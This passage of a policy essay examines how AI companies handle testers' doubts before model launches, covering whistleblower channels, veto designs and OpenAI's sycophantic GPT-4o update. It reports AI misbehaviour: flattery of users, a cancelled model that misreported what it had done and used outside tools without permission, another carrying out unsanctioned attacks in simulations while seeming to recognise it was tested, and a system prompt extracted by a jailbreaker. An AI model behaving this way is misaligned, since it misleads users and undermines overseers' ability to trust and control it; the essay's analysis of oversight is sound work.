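The main weakness is timing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns, so a tester who contacts Compliance on Monday may not get an answer before a Thursday launch. OpenAI also promises to tell anonymous reporters when a review has ended, but it doesn't promise to give them written reasons.

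The policy covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. That seems to include paid outside testers, but it is less clear whether it includes unpaid enthusiasts with early access.

### Other companies and the law

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey of AI companies, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, OpenAI linked to a public policy, while some rivals reported having policies that they kept private. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI's later update followed similar steps by Anthropic.

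Anthropic also has a narrower channel, for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. In the October 2024 version, the company promised staff a way to make these reports anonymously to the official in charge of the policy. The channel may not cover a concern such as flattery, since a model could flatter every user without breaching such a policy.

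California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to harm people one at a time. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it, but monthly updates are too slow for a launch review.

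EU law protects a wider group of people, including contractors, job applicants and volunteers, when they report suspected breaches of EU rules. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, so a tester might be protected if she had good reason to think a chatbot was manipulating people in that way. Companies have seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to respond.

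US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. That standard is broader than SB 53's, but a tester with only a vague unease would have trouble identifying a specific danger.

| Channel or law | "It encourages people to make dangerous decisions" | "Its personality seems wrong" |
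|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Covered | Only if the tester reasonably suspects harm |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy channel | Only if it involves a breach of that policy | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Rarely | Not covered |
| EU whistleblower rules | If she reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | Not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Possibly | Probably not covered |

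A law can reasonably give a warning about a biological weapon more protection than it gives every complaint about a chatbot's tone, but this difference leaves the early stage of a concern almost entirely to company policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies usually don't create rights an employee can enforce in court. The effect of a promise not to retaliate therefore depends heavily on whether staff believe it.

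### Why people stay silent

Some of the best evidence on fear of speaking up comes from the NRC's study of its own staff, which it released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

People were warier of the formal channels. In the 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought that using them hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did. Around 62% would have been willing to use them and 15% would not. Of those unwilling, 82% said they feared negative consequences.

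POGO reports that in a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions, every respondent described some negative consequence, such as being left out of meetings. The group was so small that the NRC blacked out the figures to protect people's identities, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. An earlier audit found that several employees' performance scores fell right after they filed a non-concurrence, but it couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. Even if none of this was retaliation, colleagues who hear about it may keep quiet.

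Managers' attitudes also affect whether staff raise concerns. One NRC manager who filed a dissent complained that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". An employee who hears that will think hard before filing a dissent about something she can't prove.

AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had done so. The figure alone doesn't show this, because if, say, 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up most of the cases even if reporting externally were more dangerous. AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies, which would be a simpler explanation for why staff stay silent.

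Testers also have their own reasons to stay quiet. A vague doubt is embarrassing to defend in a meeting full of charts, and raising it may seem pointless if the company has already announced the launch date. The doubt may also conflict with the company's goals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An employee who had read that memo might hesitate to say that the next model seemed to push users too much to keep talking.

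Informal objections sometimes work. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let the companion app Replika use the technology. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though it isn't clear how much the objections contributed. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users from chatbots built to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

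Anonymity can reduce fear, but it works poorly in a small team. If only three people tested long conversations about money, everyone will guess who raised a concern about those conversations. The NRC lets a dissenter work through another person, who passes questions back and forth. Rewarding dissent openly may do more to change attitudes. One part of NASA gives its highest award, which includes cash, to people who dissent to protect engineering integrity. An AI company could also thank testers whose flags turned out to be false alarms, since they are the most likely to stay quiet next time.

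### When there are too many flags

A channel that encourages people to speak up will produce many false alarms, and reviewers who keep finding nothing will start to skim. Before the NRC's reform, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced nuclear energy, argued that the agency must hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them. This is a fair point even if you want the NRC to be cautious, because an expert on a panel about a minor dispute can't investigate a serious one.

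Toyota can respond to a dozen pulls per worker because each response is small. The NRC can convene a panel for each differing professional opinion because it receives so few. Formal disputes of both kinds now arise at the NRC about ten times a year or fewer, among thousands of decisions. If a company received concerns as often as Toyota does and convened a panel for each one, the reviews would block its launches.

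Suppose testers raise 30 formal flags about a candidate model. Giving each flag a three-person panel for two days would take 180 person-days. If one person first spends half an hour on each flag with the tester who raised it, that takes 15 hours, or about two person-days. Sending the five most worrying flags to a panel adds 30 person-days, for a total of about 32.

The difficult part is choosing the five. The NRC ranks disputes by their importance to safety, but a tester with an unmeasured doubt can't show how important it is, so a strict ranking would always put "It feels off" at the bottom. It makes more sense to ask how bad the problem would be if she were right, and how much work it would take to find out. The restaurant-loan complaint would easily be chosen, because people could lose their savings and someone could test 20 other risky plans in an afternoon.

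The NRC's check for repeated issues also needs changing for chatbots. A complaint that the company investigated in March may be correct in May because the model has changed. If several testers independently raise the same doubt, the reviewer should merge their flags into one case but record how many testers raised it.

A company could also give each tester one flag per launch that guarantees a written answer from a named person before the decision. Testers could still send any number of ordinary comments, and they would have a reason to save the flag for what worried them most.

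## Whether testers' judgment should be able to stop a launch

A company can give a tester a prompt, reasoned answer to her concern and still launch the model. OpenAI overruled its testers on HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and a week after that launch it promised that doubts like theirs could block future ones. Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on who could block a launch and what it would take to do so.

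### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

In its May 2 post, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, weighing test results and people's impressions together. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good.

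OpenAI said it had always valued hands-on testing for red teaming and high-level safety checks. So the company already accepted that a person's judgment could outweigh a metric, and was extending this to model personality.

OpenAI could keep the promise by adding a sycophancy score and blocking launches based on that score, without ever stopping one because a tester objected. It also promised to block launches itself, not to let testers block them. If the people who approved HH also approve the next model's behavior, they can consider the testers' doubts and launch anyway.

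OpenAI didn't say how strong a signal has to be either. Suppose ten testers try each candidate, and each of them objects to 10% of sound candidates, 60% of those with an obvious fault and 20% of those with a subtle one. If they judge independently, the company would block these shares of candidates:

| Rule | Sound candidates | Obvious fault | Subtle fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 65% | Over 99% | 89% |
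| At least three testers must object | 7% | 99% | 32% |

Requiring three objections to block a launch prevents most false alarms, but it also lets through most faults that only one or two testers would notice, such as a model encouraging mania in a way that only a psychiatrist recognizes. Real testers' errors overlap, so in practice this rule would differ less from one that lets any single tester block a launch. A company could let a specialist block a launch alone over a danger in her own field and require several objections to a change in tone.

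Outsiders would have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps its promise, because they wouldn't know about a blocked launch unless the company announced it. Some of OpenAI's other promises from that day, such as publishing known limitations with every update, are easier to check. Auditors can test a released model, but Kirgis and colleagues concluded that robust audits require companies to be open about their updates. Even then, an audit wouldn't show what testers said before the launch. OpenAI could publish a short paragraph with each launch saying how many testers tried the final build, how many objected and who decided to go ahead.

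### The case for more power

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake with HH was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He is probably right about HH, but one case can't show how often a company would gain by listening to its testers.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, explains why testers may be overruled if they can only advise. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and almost all of HH's looked strong. AI researchers are good at raising benchmark scores, so they tend to trust what they can measure, and with so many measurements they can easily think they have covered everything that matters. A rule that gives testers' doubts extra weight would counteract that tendency.

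Lambert also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. This fits HH very well, but it is an executive's rule of thumb. Experiments at Microsoft showed that insiders were bad at predicting which features would succeed, which is a good reason not to apply the rule everywhere.

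Some critics of OpenAI wanted more than it had promised. They argued that a company should never launch a model while its testers are uneasy and nobody knows why. Under this rule, the company could still launch once it had found the cause and decided it didn't matter. The argument is stronger than it may sound because testers only need to be right that something has changed, not about whether the model is harmful. With HH, the rule would have forced somebody to find the flattery. But some unease comes from a few unlucky answers or from testers who have become pickier. There may then be no cause in the model to find, and without a time limit, one unexplained doubt could delay a launch indefinitely.

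The strongest reason to let testers stop a launch is that they can notice faults nobody has thought to test for. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, the former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing blames the HH failure on the company not running the right tests. A sycophancy test is clearly the right fix for sycophancy, but it won't catch the next fault nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's experts found such faults in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by reading conversations that had earned it a score of 98%.

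Testers are not the only check on unnamed faults, though, since the public found HH's within hours. Being able to notice a fault also doesn't automatically justify the power to stop a launch. If someone always investigated their doubts properly, testers might rarely need a veto.

### The case against

According to Lambert, the whole HH episode lasted about three and a half days. If a company can spot and reverse a bad update that quickly, extra approval steps may not be worth it, because they slow down every launch to prevent an occasional problem that lasts a few days.

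HH was unusually easy to catch, which weakens this argument. A veto would be most valuable for faults that testers notice but the public doesn't, and the public did notice HH. Nobody knows how common such faults are. If a fault is too subtle for hundreds of millions of users to complain about, ten testers may well miss it too, unless they are better than users at spotting faults.

A veto could also let a handful of people impose their taste on everyone. In its first statement on HH, OpenAI wrote that one default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. A small panel of testers can't represent all those preferences. Lambert thinks people at leading labs may lose sight of the average user because many of them work with clever prompts or special versions of the models. He also asks whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only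 for personal reflection and debate. He has no evidence for this, but if it were true, a veto would have denied most users a better assistant to protect the rest. That could still be the right decision if the rest would have been hurt badly enough.

The obvious people to hold a veto over a launch also have a stake in the outcome. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's Model Behavior team had spent years changing ChatGPT's voice from that of "a prudent robot" to a warm friend's. Such a team knows more about tone than anyone else in the company, but it also has its own idea of how the product should sound and could use a veto to defend that idea against users who want something different.

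False alarms also do harm, and even if testers are fairly good, most of the launches they stop could turn out to be fine. A veto might also make testers report fewer doubts. Someone with a small worry may mention it if that leads to an hour's investigation, but keep it to herself if it would cancel the launch and annoy a hundred colleagues. Toyota's workers may pull the cord so readily partly because it rarely stops the line.

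### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which tended to flatter users, with GPT-5, which was much less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. Many users were upset and demanded the old model back, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes GPT-5 as technically sharp but lacking the warmth that had kept people coming back, and reports that some commenters said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

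Platformer reported that Altman remarked on how attached some people were to particular models. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him admitting that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even though he thought GPT-5 was better in most ways.

This is good evidence that the people who build a chatbot can misjudge what its users want. It is weaker evidence about testers, because Altman didn't say in his admission whether any of them had warned him. Users also complained about several things. OpenAI had removed the menu for choosing a model, which broke some people's workflows, so some of those who cancelled may have done so for that reason rather than because they wanted a warmer chatbot. The people who complained may also have been a small share of users, as with HH.

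The users' preference also doesn't settle what OpenAI should have done. Users in the A/B test preferred HH, and a vocal group later preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5. Both groups preferred the model more inclined to agree with them, so testers who use a veto to protect users from flattery will often be defending the less popular model. That is the main reason to have such a veto, but also a reason to be wary of it, because specialists can easily believe that users don't know what's good for them.

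OpenAI settled this disagreement by letting paying users keep GPT-4o. Offering a choice works well for disagreements about style but less well for disagreements about harm, because the people who most want an agreeable model may be the ones it hurts.

### Five ways to share the decision

A company can give testers' doubts some weight without letting testers decide everything. The table compares five designs by what each would probably have done to HH and how each could go wrong.

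| Design | Likely result for HH | Who could abuse it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto for the testers | Stopped, if the testers had been willing to use it | Testers defending their own taste or past work | Managers appoint testers who rarely object |
| Pause of fixed length after a flag | Launched about a week late, perhaps with changes | Anyone who wants a rival team's launch to slip | The product team waits for the pause to end |
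| Burden of proof on those who want to launch | Delayed until someone checked for flattery | Testers who reject every explanation | The product team runs an easy test |
| Written reason for overruling | Launched | Managers who want cover for a decision they have already made | The same paragraph appears every time |
| Limited release | Launched, unless the trial group included people likely to complain | A company that gives a "trial" to millions | The company picks users or metrics that favor the candidate |

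Whether an absolute veto would have stopped the launch depends on how worried the testers were. If they warned against the release, as The Decoder puts it, they would presumably have used a veto. But if they had only the slight doubt that OpenAI describes, they might not have wanted to cancel a launch when every metric looked good.

A pause of five working days would have given someone plenty of time to compare HH's praise with the previous version's, and might also have revealed part of the cause. Georgetown Law relays a post by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that message and said it told the model to try to match the user's vibe (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI could have changed the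 message in minutes, but HH might then still have launched with most of the flattery it had learned in training. A pause also achieves nothing unless someone has the job of investigating, because otherwise the same people will look at the same A/B results a week later.

Shifting the burden of proof to the people who want to launch deals with that problem. They have to find out what is bothering the testers and show that it is acceptable. With HH, they couldn't have relied on its A/B win, which didn't distinguish between flattery and usefulness. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so they would have had to put together a rough one, which would probably have been enough because HH's flattery was so blatant. The Challenger engineers, by contrast, in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

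Nobody can prove that nothing is wrong with a model, so this design needs a limit. For example, the company could let the launch go ahead if a named reviewer outside the product team has searched for a week and found nothing serious. With that limit, this design seems the best of the five for a case like HH, because it guarantees that someone investigates and doesn't require the testers to be certain.

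Requiring a written reason for launching despite the testers' complaint would probably have changed little on its own. OpenAI had a reason, which was that users who tried HH liked it, and somebody would have written that down and launched. The writer might have noticed that this didn't answer the complaint, but could also have overlooked it while trying to finish the launch. Still, writing the reason down would have taken ten minutes and recorded who made the decision, so a company could sensibly require it along with any of the other designs.

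HH had already been through one limited release, the A/B test, and a larger random group would probably have liked it too. OpenAI's May post also proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for some launches, which might have worked better on HH. Alpha volunteers probably resemble the vocal users who complained first, and some of them would have asked about an idea like the soggy cereal cafe within a day. They would be a poor choice for finding a fault that mostly affects lonely people or beginners.

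All five designs give engineers a reason to train the model to please the testers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Goldman, warned that a company telling a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". An absolute veto gives engineers a stronger reason to please the testers, because every launch then depends on the opinion of the same few people. Bringing in new testers for each launch helps, particularly if engineers haven't seen the kinds of conversation those testers like to try.

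Late changes can also bypass testers, even when nobody intends it. After early reviewers criticized GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If he is right, any approval based on the earlier build was also out of date. When a company says it has fixed a problem, the tester who raised it should get at least a day with the final build before launch.

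### What has happened since

The clearest case of OpenAI stopping a launch over behavior came in September 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over concerns researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, at times reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

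OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat deception, among other behavior problems, as a possible reason to block a launch. The cancellation is decent evidence that this promise, or something like it, has had some effect. It doesn't show that an impression alone would be enough to stop a launch. Jain pointed to two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, as Kanchwala also reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The researchers' concerns may have prompted those evaluations or come from them.

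*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The consequences could have been worse, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, Gangwar, 2026), so its customers still had a flagship model that was only weeks old. Giving up a launch is harder for a company whose current model is a year behind its rivals.

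Two months later, OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, although people with early access had complained about it. Keverenge reports that they praised its unconventional solutions and its ability to find problems that other models missed, but said that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. In the launch announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Altman put off making the models nicer to work with until upcoming releases.

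These two cases can't show whether OpenAI stops launches for bad scores but not for bad impressions, because the models' faults also differed in seriousness. A model that hides what it has done is more dangerous than one that writes confusing summaries.

Users found GPT-5.1, released about six months after the promise, overfamiliar. Three months earlier, users had called the previous model cold, though they may not have been the same users. OpenAI's account of the complaints about GPT-5.1 doesn't include what testers thought before the launch. They may have missed the problem, in which case a veto wouldn't have helped, or they may have considered it harmless, or raised it and been overruled.

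Launching GPT-5.5 with an instruction to suppress its habit of mentioning goblins seems reasonable, since the habit was mostly harmless and removing it at the source could have meant retraining a frontier model. With an absolute veto, one irritated tester could have insisted on that. Relying on an instruction would be much harder to defend for a serious fault, because it suppresses the behavior only where the instruction is present.

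Anthropic did something similar for a more serious problem with Sonnet 4.6's answers about self-harm. In both cases, people's observations changed what users got without stopping the launch. Such patches may be the usual result of a tester's objection, but they are easier to see than a two-week delay, which a company has no reason to announce, so we can't tell from the public record how often testers' doubts have delayed a model.

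OpenAI has also turned more of its behavioral concerns into tests. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents new alignment evaluations and concludes that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting safety and security boundaries. But according to Jackson, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Both findings could be accurate, because the tests differed and the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's document would have been less concerned about the model.

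Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such decisions to any private company. He wants governments to be able to assess models before release. Government assessment could work for deception, which an outside body can test for. It would work less well for a model that just feels off, because an official who has used it for a day knows less about it than the company's own testers. In those cases, an outside body could more usefully check whether the testers had the final build, whether their objections reached the person who approved the launch, and what that person wrote in reply.
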